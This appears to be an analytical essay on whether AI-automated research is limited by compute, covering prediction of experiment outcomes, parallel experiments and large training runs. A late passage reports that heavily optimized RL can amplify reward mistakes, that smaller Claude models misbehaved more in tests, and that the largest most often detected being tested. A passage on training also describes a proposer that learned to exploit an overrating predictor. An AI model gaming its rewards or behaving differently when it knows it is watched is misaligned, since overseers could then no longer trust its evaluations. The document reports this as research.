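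Microsoft AI also guides pretraining this way, using nearly 40 private tests that measure loss on material such as code and worked solutions, partly because the ability to handle multiple-choice questions appears only in surprisingly large models. These tests make small experiments more informative, but only about skills for which someone has already collected examples, which leaves out new kinds of ability.

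### Architectures and reinforcement learning

Small runs can show much of a new architecture's effect on loss, but they don't automatically show how fast it will run on thousands of chips. Microsoft AI compared its layout, which alternates ordinary and mixture-of-experts layers, with one that used experts in every layer. A version of the alternative needed about 3% less arithmetic to reach the same loss. Measured by training time, however, it was only 0.82 times as efficient, so the company kept its own layout.

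The company made this comparison on models with up to 2.6 billion active parameters, those a model uses for each token. The final model had about 35 billion and trained on several times more text per parameter than is usual in the company's architecture experiments, so its training run took roughly 1,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the comparison. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the alternative would have done better at full size, and the company probably doesn't know either, since finding out would take a second full run.

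Reinforcement learning is harder still to study in small models, because a model learns from its own successes. If a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts contains a success only about 6% of the time, so training rarely has a success to reinforce. A larger model that succeeds one time in five would have many in each batch. A training method could therefore fail on the small model but work very well on the large one. Easier problems would give the small model more successes, but a method that works on them may not work on hard problems that take hours.

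Researchers may be able to use a short run on a large model instead of a full run on a small one. Microsoft AI reports that its model's scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of reinforcement learning, over thousands of steps. When a trend is that regular, the early part of a run helps researchers forecast the rest. But this shortens only the reinforcement learning, and it still requires a pretrained large model.

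## Tests of predicting experiments without running them

A reliable prediction would save more compute than a small run, because it needs no training run. In the usual test, a person or model reads descriptions of two methods and the benchmarks they will be scored on, then predicts which method will score higher. Because there are only two options, random guessing is right half the time.

### People and models compared

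In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could predict which of two competing ideas from AI conference papers had won on more benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs of ideas for training and 1,585 for testing. GPT-4.1 had learned from text up to June 2024. To keep it from having seen the answers, they included at least one later idea in every test pair and let its search tool retrieve only earlier papers.

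After further training on the 6,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better idea 77% of the time. Without that training it scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than chance. But they counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the better idea in both orders, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. The unmodified model may therefore have had some skill.

Language-processing researchers did surprisingly badly at judging pairs in their own areas. Majority votes by groups of five were right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the trained system. But each researcher spent only about nine minutes on a pair, and the system's lead was only seven pairs. The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%) built from unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen. Guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is fairly weak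 evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

Other tests compare finished programs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, used 18,438 pairs of programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine learning tasks. The best model picked the better program 61.5% of the time. Running both programs and comparing their scores on practice data identified the better one only 72.2% of the time, because practice scores don't always match final ones. The model's improvement over guessing was thus about half that of running the programs. It was less accurate with longer lists, picking the best of five programs 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

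A researcher also wants to know how much an idea will help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five recent models to predict the change in score from 269 ideas on eight small tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only half of the variation in results, and it underestimated large changes. Real research may be harder to predict, because its ideas are all meant to improve the score, whereas Bansal and colleagues also requested ideas that would lower it.

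Models are getting better at predicting experimental results, though not especially fast. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments after reading about earlier ones in the same project. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by October 2030.

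### How much an imperfect screen saves

Suppose automated researchers have 100 ideas, of which 10 would work. Testing them all takes 10 runs per success. A screen that passes 70% of the good ideas and rejects 70% of the bad ones lets through 7 good ideas and 27 bad ones. The researchers then need 34 runs to get 7 successes, or about 5 runs per success.

Losing three good ideas matters little if ideas are easy to generate and similar in value, because starting with 143 ideas instead of 100 would produce 10 successes from 49 runs.

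More generally, if there are n bad ideas for every good one, the number of runs per success is

1 + n × (share of bad ideas passed) / (share of good ideas passed)

| Good ideas passed and bad ideas rejected | Runs per success if 1 idea in 10 works | Runs per success if 1 idea in 100 works |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | 10 | 100 |
| 60% | 7 | 67 |
| 70% | 4.9 | 43 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 26 |
| 90% | 2 | 12 |

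Accuracy on pairs can be converted to the percentages in this table by assuming that the predictor's ratings of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, 77% accuracy on pairs corresponds to the 70% screen. The 64% that Wen's system achieved on unpublished ideas corresponds to the 60% screen, which reduces the number of runs per success by only 30%. A 70% screen can reduce that number by at most a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, however rare good ideas are.

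### Learning from past experiments

Models predict experimental results much better when they can read the results of related experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 H100 hours. They define a research world model as one that predicts what a proposed change would do in a particular research setting. They measured how well the model's ranking of proposals matched the ranking by actual results, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Across five settings, the average score rose from 0.51 without past records to 0.77 with records from the same setting.

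Records of past experiments improved predictions more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61 without records at its lowest reasoning level and 0.65 at its highest. With records, it scored 0.89 even at the lowest level. The weakest of 13 models with records also did slightly better than the strongest without them. So most of the improvement came from experiments that had already been run, and abundant AI labor would not have provided it. A leading company has years of such records, although they cover its older methods better than its newest ones.

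In a separate test, records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73, but such records can mislead. Most variants of the Muon optimizer had helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method predicted that one of them would also help Nanochat, a small language model. Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the results worse. The language model being tested predicted almost exactly how much worse, even without any records.

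Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring 16 proposals costs about $6, or 5% of the cost of a typical experiment in their collection. The benefit over a whole project was fairly modest. When the predictor chose 24 of 128 proposals over eight rounds, having past records from the same setting increased the best improvement it found by 15.8%.

### Predictors inside research agents

An agent can use a predictor to compare many programs before running one. Zheng and colleagues built ForeAgent, which writes ten candidate programs and uses predictions to choose which to run. On five tasks, ForeAgent reached its best results in about a sixth of the time an ordinary agent took, and those results were 6% better.

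*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 20 tasks and ten attempts at each, with each attempt running for 24 hours on one chip. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidates and ran the one the predictor selected. This raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. The average rose to 0.729 when the predictor could run small pilot experiments before selecting. Both versions took about 15 hours to match what the unguided agent achieved in 24, as if they had 1.6 times as much compute. In the economic model, this would raise b, the useful evidence from each unit of compute, and therefore the ceiling on the pace of research.

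Foster and colleagues also estimated what perfect selection would achieve. They ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the best, without counting the extra time. The score rose only to 0.748, or 0.759 when they chose candidates by their results on the final test. Better prediction of the next step could therefore have raised the score only a little more, and the agent would have needed better candidates to score much higher.

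These agents still spend their whole budget on experiments. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of predictions replacing some experiments. It uses a small model trained on about 500,000 past runs to predict everything a program would print, including error messages and scores. The model's predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs on familiar tasks, but only 53.3% on three tasks it had not trained on.

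When this model was confident, the agent used its prediction and skipped the run. This cut the time spent on real runs by 30 to 40%, with broadly similar results. But the agent still ran every program that the model expected to be the best so far, because it needed a real score before submitting a program.

Agents can also start a run and stop it early. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings and code, and asked them to forecast the rest. In a pilot study, GPT-5.6 Sol used such forecasts to choose which pretraining runs to continue. It came very close to the best available result with 34 to 43% less training compute than a rule that continued whichever runs were currently ahead, but no method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

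At current accuracy, predictors mostly change the order of experiments and remove some of the less important ones. An agent with a fixed budget usually uses the compute this saves to run other experiments, so it learns more from the same total.

### Training an AI researcher on predictions

Predictions can also replace experiments that would be too expensive to run. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to propose better research ideas, but it needs a score for each of thousands of proposals. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that testing one proposal on a model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip. Testing 25,600 proposals would take about 1.15 million chip-hours and cost more than $16 million.

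One test used GPT-6 Sol, with its parameters fixed, as a research world model. GPT-6 Sol read the results of 100 real experiments, then predicted how much each new proposal would help. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, learned to make proposals with high predicted benefit. Training involved scoring roughly 24,600 proposals but running only 200 experiments, including the first 100.

Lin and colleagues then tested the final proposals by training models. On new tasks with ordinary language models, the trained Qwen's average proposal reduced the loss by 0.017 bits per byte of text. Before training, its average proposal had made the loss worse. GPT-6 Sol's own proposals reduced the loss by about 0.006, whether or not it had 300 real results to learn from. The trained Qwen also did better than GPT-6 Sol on a family of models that Lin's team had left out of training. But 39% of Qwen's proposals on the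 new tasks still made the loss worse, down from 70% before training.

This is strong evidence that research skills learned from predicted results can carry over to real experiments. It doesn't mean a company could cancel 99% of its existing experiments, since nobody would have paid for the 24,600 runs in the first place.

The 100 later runs were essential to this result. At three points in training, the team ran the proposals with the highest predictions and updated the predictor with the results. In a version without these updates, the predictor's accuracy on pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing, because Qwen learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. For example, the predictor rated a harmful optimizer change as helpful for Nanochat, and that change grew from 30% to 79% of Qwen's Nanochat proposals. With updates, its share fell to 8%, and accuracy on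 pairs stayed between 61% and 69%.

The same problem could affect any company that uses a predictor to choose from a very long list of ideas. The highest ratings go partly to the best ideas and partly to those the predictor overrates most, so a longer list can make the top choices less reliable. More AI labor would produce longer lists, but the company would still need experiments to find the predictor's mistakes.

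### Unexpected successes and large experiments

Running only the highest-rated ideas shows which ones a predictor overrates, but not which good ideas it rejects. In one of Bansal's tests, GPT-6 Astra had to propose a change that would make a dog-breed classifier worse. It suggested much stronger regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, at the start of training. Claude Opus 5.5 also expected this to do harm. The change substantially improved the classifier, but a screen based on either model's prediction would have discarded it.

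Such mistakes lose a lot of value if unexpected ideas are the most valuable. Suppose that one of the 10 good ideas in the earlier example is worth as much as the other nine together, and that the screen has a 20% chance of passing it. Screening then raises the value gained per run by about a third, whereas the ordinary 70% screen doubles it.

One remedy is to choose some ideas to run because their predictions are uncertain. Ko and colleagues gave uncertain programs a bonus when choosing improvements, which raised the agent's average position on competition leaderboards from the 39th percentile to the 45th. But exploration also uses real runs. In Lin's experiments, choosing the update runs at random instead of by rating reduced the trained model's average gain from 0.017 to 0.011.

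Nobody has properly tested these predictors on ideas without precedent. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 solutions that AI agents submitted in their trials and found no component that was new to the research literature. Tests that use agents' proposals therefore mostly measure how accurate the predictions are for combinations and variations of known methods.

Predictions about large experiments are almost as untested. The experiments in Wang's collection that used the most compute trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning to write code. They averaged about 400 H100-hours each, which a company with 100,000 H100s could supply in about 15 seconds. The predictor had only 34 past records in this setting, and its ranking score of 0.62 was the lowest of the five settings. A company has even fewer past results from near-frontier experiments, where skipping a single run would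 save the most compute.

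## Which experiments can run in parallel

A company still has to run the experiments whose results it can't predict, and how long they take depends on how many can run at once. Two quantities set the minimum: the total work, which is the time all the experiments would take one after another, and the critical path, here the longest chain of experiments that each depend on the last. If a company has slots for P experiments at once, then

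duration ≥ the larger of (total work ÷ P) and (critical path)

Suppose a project consists of 60 one-day experiments, and the company has slots to run 20 at a time. If no experiment depends on another, the project takes 3 days. If the experiments fall into 12 rounds of five, and each round depends on the one before, it takes 12 days, and 15 of the 20 slots stay empty.

| Slots | Days if all 60 are independent | Days in 12 rounds of five | Days in one chain of 60 |
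|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 20 | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| 60 | 1 | 12 | 60 |

Faster thinking shortens the project at first, because people need time between rounds. If a human team spends two days interpreting results and writing code after each round but the last, the 12 rounds take 34 days. Agents that did this work in minutes would finish in about 12 days. Shortening the project further would require fewer rounds or shorter ones.

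### Dividing a fixed cluster

A company with a fixed number of chips can run more experiments at once only by giving each one fewer chips. If it runs 40 experiments at a time instead of 20, each gets half as many chips and runs at half the speed, so the company completes no more experiments per week.

The company could instead concentrate its chips on fewer experiments at a time. If an experiment ran 20 times as fast on 20 times as many chips, it would take 72 minutes, and the company could run all 60 one after another and still finish in three days. This would be better than running them side by side, because the company would learn something after every run. The 12-round project would also take three days, since each experiment in a round could use four slots and finish in six hours.

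Real training runs don't spread across chips this well, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) estimates the effect for an image-recognition model that took 24 days to train on one older Nvidia chip. To keep at least 75% of the ideal speed, a run could use at most 16 chips. At 75%, the model trains in two days, 12 times sooner, but a cluster of 128 chips completes only four models a day, a quarter fewer than the 5.3 it would complete with one chip per model.

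Combining slots to run one experiment faster can be worth the lost efficiency when experiments depend on one another. Suppose a project has 12 rounds and takes 12 days with one slot per experiment. If four slots together run each experiment 3.2 times as fast, which is 80% of the ideal speedup, the project takes 3.75 days. But if each experiment already uses as many chips as it can, the project still takes 12 days.

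### Searching many settings at once

Searches for good hyperparameters give some of the clearest measurements of what parallel experiments can do. The simplest method, grid search, tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Bergstra and Bengio (2012) found in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that random combinations gave models as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time. This is because often only a few settings matter much. If only one of two settings matters, nine runs on a grid try three values of it, while nine random runs try nine. The runs in a random search can also all happen at once, because none depends on another.

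Bayesian optimization instead uses the results so far to choose the next run. It may need fewer runs, but it is sequential by nature. If 100 runs start together, the method has to choose all of them before it has any of their results.

Successive halving lets researchers learn from results without a long chain of runs. They train many settings briefly, keep the best fraction, train those for longer, and repeat. In an example from Li and colleagues, nine settings get one unit of training each, the best three get three units each, and the best one gets nine. This takes 27 units, compared with 81 for training all nine fully. If each stage continues from saved models, the total falls to 21, and the winner can finish as soon as it would have in one uninterrupted run. The savings grow with the number of settings. Starting with 256 and keeping the best quarter each time takes as much compute as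 five full runs, instead of 256.

In the original method, every stage has to wait for its slowest run. An asynchronous version promotes a run as soon as it ranks near the top of those that have finished, and starts a new run when there is nothing to promote. It promotes some runs by mistake, but the share should shrink as the number of runs grows. Li and colleagues tested it on two image-recognition tasks. On the harder one, using 25 machines instead of one cut the search from about 700 minutes to under 25 minutes. On the easier one, the 25 machines were ten times as fast as one machine, so they used 2.5 times as much compute to get the same result. With 500 machines, the method found good settings for a language model in about the time it takes to train one model. It was three times as fast as Google's tuning service, which chose settings from earlier results but ran without early stopping.

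Nobody knows in advance how early a run can safely be stopped. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) therefore runs successive halving at several levels of strictness, and it was still more than ten times as fast as popular Bayesian methods on some problems. A rule that stops runs very early would be risky for the optimizers that Wen and colleagues compared, because some of them changed rank late in training.

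In all of these searches, people had chosen the range of settings beforehand. AI agents can run similar searches and also come up with the options themselves. SkyPilot, which develops software for running jobs on cloud computers, tried this with autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a coding agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the loss falls. With 16 chips, the agent submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours. SkyPilot estimates, from a simulation, that one chip would have needed 72 hours to reach the same loss. By that estimate, the parallel search was nine times as fast but used about 1.8 times as much compute.

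The agent also searched differently with more chips. It tested six model widths in a single round and saw that wider models did better, whereas an agent with one chip might have tried one width, seen no gain and moved on. But the search still went through five phases, each based on what the agent had learned in the one before. For example, it couldn't tune the wider model until it knew that wider was better.

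Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's plan to have a swarm of agents tune small models together and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. This is successive halving with model size in place of training time, so its success depends on how well results from small models predict results from large ones.

### One long run or several short ones

With equal budgets, parallel agents often do better than a single agent that works for longer, provided they share what they find. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a research agent from Meta on 30 machine learning competitions, using either one chip or eight. For the same total chip-hours, the eight-chip version did slightly worse at first and then better. At 144 chip-hours, which it reached in an eighth of the time, it ranked 7.5 percentile points higher on the competition leaderboards. But when the eight-chip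 agents couldn't build on earlier solutions, their results leveled off at about the same point as the one-chip version's.

The formula that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to their results implies that the best number of agents grows with the square root of compute. With four times the compute, a company should run twice as many agents for twice as long. They tested only up to eight agents, so this may not hold for thousands.

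One reason long runs do badly is that agents get stuck on their early ideas. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started the same agent eight times on the same task, and the runs leveled off at scores between 68 and 100. They also compared three ways of using the same computing budget on 13 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single long run averaged 0.47, the best of four shorter runs averaged 0.54, and a long run with short periods of parallel exploration averaged 0.78. In those periods, which came at the start and again a third and two-thirds of the way through, four copies of the agent worked in parallel and only the best one continued. Each later copy received the current files but not the conversation that had produced them. The budget covered only the agents' own computation, so the study doesn't show how best to divide chips among training runs.

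Giving an agent more time can improve its results less than adding a second agent. In one test in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a single agent's average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for six hours raised the average by 5.4 points.

Splitting a budget among too many parallel attempts also fails. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that parallel attempts help only once each has enough compute to make progress, and that newer models generally gain less from them. Some tasks don't suit parallel work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), groups of agents did 39 to 70% worse than one agent on planning tasks in which each step restricted the next, because coordination used up part of a fixed budget.

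### Repeated work

Researchers who work in parallel without communicating will sometimes run the same experiment. If 100 agents each pick at random from 100 equally good ideas, they test only about 63 different ones. Copies of one model may also favor the same ideas, as Lambert expects. If all 100 agents choose from the same 20 ideas, at least 80 of their experiments are repeats.

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), three agents independently proposed changes to a small language model. Over many rounds, they kept shrinking the same part of the network instead of trying other changes. They still found more improvements than a team of specialists who edited one script in turn, partly because the specialists' shared code crashed more often.

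Copies of one AI can avoid some of this by sharing findings instantly. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared log and made each one claim a distinct approach before starting, which takes little effort and prevents exact repeats. When one agent found a better design for a small image classifier, the other three adopted it within ten minutes.

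Agents that share everything may all end up working on the same solution. Wang and colleagues compared different ways of organizing 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten, with only the best team's result counting, beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30% on all four tasks where both were tested. Putting one agent in charge made small teams worse, because the others had to wait for it. A company with a very large number of automated researchers might therefore do best to keep some groups from sharing their work with each other for a while, even though sharing would take no time.

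More agents can also mean fewer improvements per experiment. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents speed up a program for a simulated chip. One agent improved on the best result so far in 24 of 56 tests, while four agents did so in only 54 of 596, although their final program ran 18% faster. Duplication probably explains only part of this drop, since improvements also get harder to find as a program approaches its limit.

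### Combining separate improvements

Improvements that agents find separately may not work together. A single agent avoids this problem because it tests each change on top of all the earlier ones. Karpathy's first overnight run of autoresearch found about 20 improvements this way, according to SkyPilot, and together they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%. If 20 agents had each found one of these improvements starting from the original script, somebody would still have had to merge them, and 20 changes form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations.

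If most changes are compatible, agents could merge 20 of them in five rounds of tests instead of 19 by combining them in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. But the total gain may be disappointing, as it was for the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested.

Park's team describes a successful merger. Four agents spent 96 hours trying to build the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. One agent had reached 1,993 bytes when the team's best was 1,970, and it combined part of its version with a teammate's design. The first variants failed the accuracy test, but a later one passed at 1,960 bytes, and small changes brought this down to 1,957. The best of four agents working independently reached only 3,160 bytes. So agents can combine their work effectively, but the merger took new experiments, which could not start until the agents had found the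 parts to combine.

### Decisions that have to wait

An experiment has to wait for another when its design depends on the other's result. Researchers can't tune a new architecture before they choose it, or fix a fault like the instability of hyper-connections before they see it. Most post-training experiments need a pretrained model, and a company can't sensibly decide what goes into its final run until its large tests have finished. Instant communication between agents doesn't shorten these waits, because the agents have no result to share until the experiment ends.

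A company can sometimes start the next round of experiments early by guessing. If the best of five experiments determines which five come next, running two rounds at once means running the follow-ups to every possible winner, which takes 30 experiments instead of 10. Running three rounds at once takes 155 instead of 15. The number of experiments grows so quickly that guessing makes sense only for a round or two, and only if the company has spare chips.

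In the 12-round project, the 15 empty slots are enough to start the next round for three of the five possible winners. If the company picks those three at random, they will include the actual winner 60% of the time, and the project will take about eight days instead of 12. A predictor that was right 80% of the time would cut this to about seven. Predictions that aren't reliable enough to replace experiments could still be useful here, since a wrong guess uses only chips that would have been idle.

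Researchers can guess an experiment's result and start the next experiment early only if they can list the possible results and know what they would do about each. They usually can when they are tuning a learning rate, but if a result is one they couldn't anticipate, the next experiment has to wait for it.

How much this slows research depends mostly on how long each experiment takes. Autoresearch takes about six minutes per round, so an agent can make 80 decisions in eight hours, each based on the last. If each decision required a week-long training run, the same 80 would take about a year and a half, however many agents worked on them.

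## Records of large training runs

The longest wait in AI research is usually for the company's next main model, and there is a strong case that nobody can remove this step. AI systems that discover a better architecture or dataset don't become more capable until someone trains a new model with it. That training is sequential, because each update to the parameters starts from the last one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that pretraining the most powerful systems can occupy large data centers for several months. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, post-training and scaffolding can improve an old model only to a limited extent.

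Full-size runs also go wrong in ways that smaller ones don't. When Google trained the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM in 2022, the loss spiked on about 20 occasions, which had not happened with the smaller versions. Engineers restarted training from a point shortly before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches of text. The same batches caused no trouble at a different point in training, so the text itself wasn't at fault. Neither a small run nor a careful reading of the data would have revealed the problem.

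But a step that nobody can remove may still become shorter or less frequent. In the hypothetical 100-day project, the 20-day final run limits the speedup to a factor of five. Cutting the run to five days would raise the limit to 20, and so would doing a 20-day run for only one project in four. With the second option, however, finished improvements would have to wait for the next run, and the AI researchers would not benefit from them until then.

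### How long large runs take

The developers of four large models published enough detail to compare their runs. One of the models, BLOOM, came from BigScience, an international research collaboration, and the other three came from companies.

| Model | Year | Chips | Operations | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 384 | 4 × 10^23 | about 117 days |
| PaLM | 2022 | up to 6,144 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 days |
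| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | up to 16,384 | 3.8 × 10^25 | at least 78 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 54 days |

Meta's Llama run used almost 100 times as much compute as BLOOM's but took less time, because Meta had far more chips and they were faster. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training runs for notable models had lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010. Over the same period, the compute used for leading models grew four to five times a year, so longer runs account for only a small part of the growth. Companies seem to choose a length of a few months and then use as much compute as they can afford in that time.

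Better engineering could recover very little of that time. During 54 days of the Llama run, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. The run still spent more than 90% of the time training, so an automated engineer that prevented every crash would have shortened it by less than a tenth.

Using more chips could shorten a run much further. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 240,000 updates of 20 seconds each. If enough extra chips cut each update to two seconds, the run would take five and a half days. Making updates much shorter than that would be hard because the chips have to exchange results before every update. Bigger batches would mean fewer updates, but beyond some size they add little to what the model learns from each one. With present methods, the shortest possible run of this kind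 would probably take days rather than weeks.

### Where the compute goes

A company with a fixed supply of chips can speed up its final run only by taking chips from other work. That may be acceptable, because at the 10% share of research compute that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's final runs in 2024, all of the company's research chips together could do a year's final runs in about 36 days. At that share, eliminating final runs would free enough chips for only 11% more experiments. The line between final runs and experiments is a little blurry, because a large run that the company abandons counts as an experiment.

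No comparable estimate exists for Anthropic, but its spending is better documented. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development, with less than a third going to serving customers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in one week, AI-driven research used about 12% of research compute and safety work about 6%.

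Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed this to algorithmic progress, which he said had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 70 million hours for 10^26 operations, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. That is at most about 3% of what Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of the year. The calculation is rough, since Anthropic uses several kinds of chips at prices it negotiates privately, but it suggests that final training runs are a small part of Anthropic's research compute too.

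Kaplan's statement does not rule out some much larger runs. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26. He also guesses that Anthropic may have partly distilled one of the smaller models from a larger one. If so, and if the published figure excludes the larger model's training, the smaller model depended on more compute than that figure.

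Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article. A run of that size would take about a month on 100,000 H100s. This is good evidence that the final run doesn't have to keep growing.

This record is much weaker evidence that research could keep its pace with a fixed supply of chips. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. The algorithms that made small final runs possible were developed while Anthropic's spending on compute grew about fourfold a year. Better algorithms may have eased the bottleneck at the final run by relying heavily on compute in earlier research.

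### Starting from an existing model

Companies can train from scratch less often by continuing to pretrain a model they already have. In the scaling law from earlier, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, more text (D) shrinks the last term, but the middle term stays the same because the model keeps its size (N). If a and b are both 0.3 and the company originally divided its compute optimally between model size and text, the two terms start out equal.

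| Total compute, compared with the original run | Excess loss removed by continuing | Excess loss removed by a larger new model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 25% | 29% |
| 100 times | 37% | 50% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 100% |

For a tenfold increase in compute, continuing to train an existing model does nearly as well as starting again. But it saves only the compute already spent, a tenth of the total, and it needs ten times as much good text as the original run. Developers normally lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and they have to raise it again to continue, which can temporarily undo some of what the model has learned. They also can't easily switch an existing model to a very different architecture, so they have to wait for a new run to use one.

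Anthropic may already be making new models by continuing earlier training runs. 机器之心 lists unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 with pretraining losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. Full runs of two or three months could produce models this often only if they overlapped. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are both probably continuing earlier runs, and that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, though he is guessing from the published losses.

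Engineers can get around a model's fixed size by growing it. They copy some of its layers to make it deeper, or copy parts of each layer to make a mixture of experts, and then resume training. The larger model starts with much of what the smaller one learned, but the copies all do the same thing at first and need further training to become useful. Distillation transfers what a large model has learned to a small one, and can be much cheaper than training the small model on raw text alone. A company can therefore turn one expensive run into several products, but somebody has to train the large model first, and distillation alone rarely makes the small model much better than the large one.

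### Improving a model after pretraining

Reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot without another pretraining run. Kaplan compared models from both companies on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within each company.

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
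| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models gained more than ten points in eight months with almost the same loss. OpenAI's o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although its pretraining result was clearly worse. By contrast, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of that year, without a similar acceleration in capabilities.

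In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue without better pretraining. He compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models were equally good at predicting text. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. If this held at leading companies, giving up new pretraining would roughly halve the pace of progress.

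Ivanov doubts, with good reason, that the result would carry over to a company that had no other way to improve its models. His models come from the first years of large-scale reinforcement learning, when many gains were easy to find. Pachocki's view implies that such gains will eventually shrink unless the base model improves. Reinforcement learning is also a training step with serial updates, so relying on it more would replace part of the wait with another wait.

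It may also make models less safe. Anthropic's training includes thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan warns that heavy optimization magnifies any mistake in how those environments give rewards. In automated tests of four recent Claude models that went through post-training together, the largest misbehaved least and the smallest most. He considers this result preliminary, partly because the largest was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

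A model can also perform better without more training if it gets more compute for each task. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026) describes recent models that keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used in training. This could let a company do research now with a level of performance it would otherwise have to wait for. But the company needs the extra compute for every task, whereas it does a training run once, and if its supply of chips is fixed, the extra compute leaves less for experiments.

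### When each run is shorter than the last

Forethought's main reply to the retraining problem is that better algorithms can shorten the runs. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers then make training 30 times more efficient. They could use the whole gain to train a more powerful model, or make the next run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for capability. The table extends Forethought's example to four runs, each with a new 30-fold gain. Power in the table is the compute the original algorithms would need to train an equally good model.

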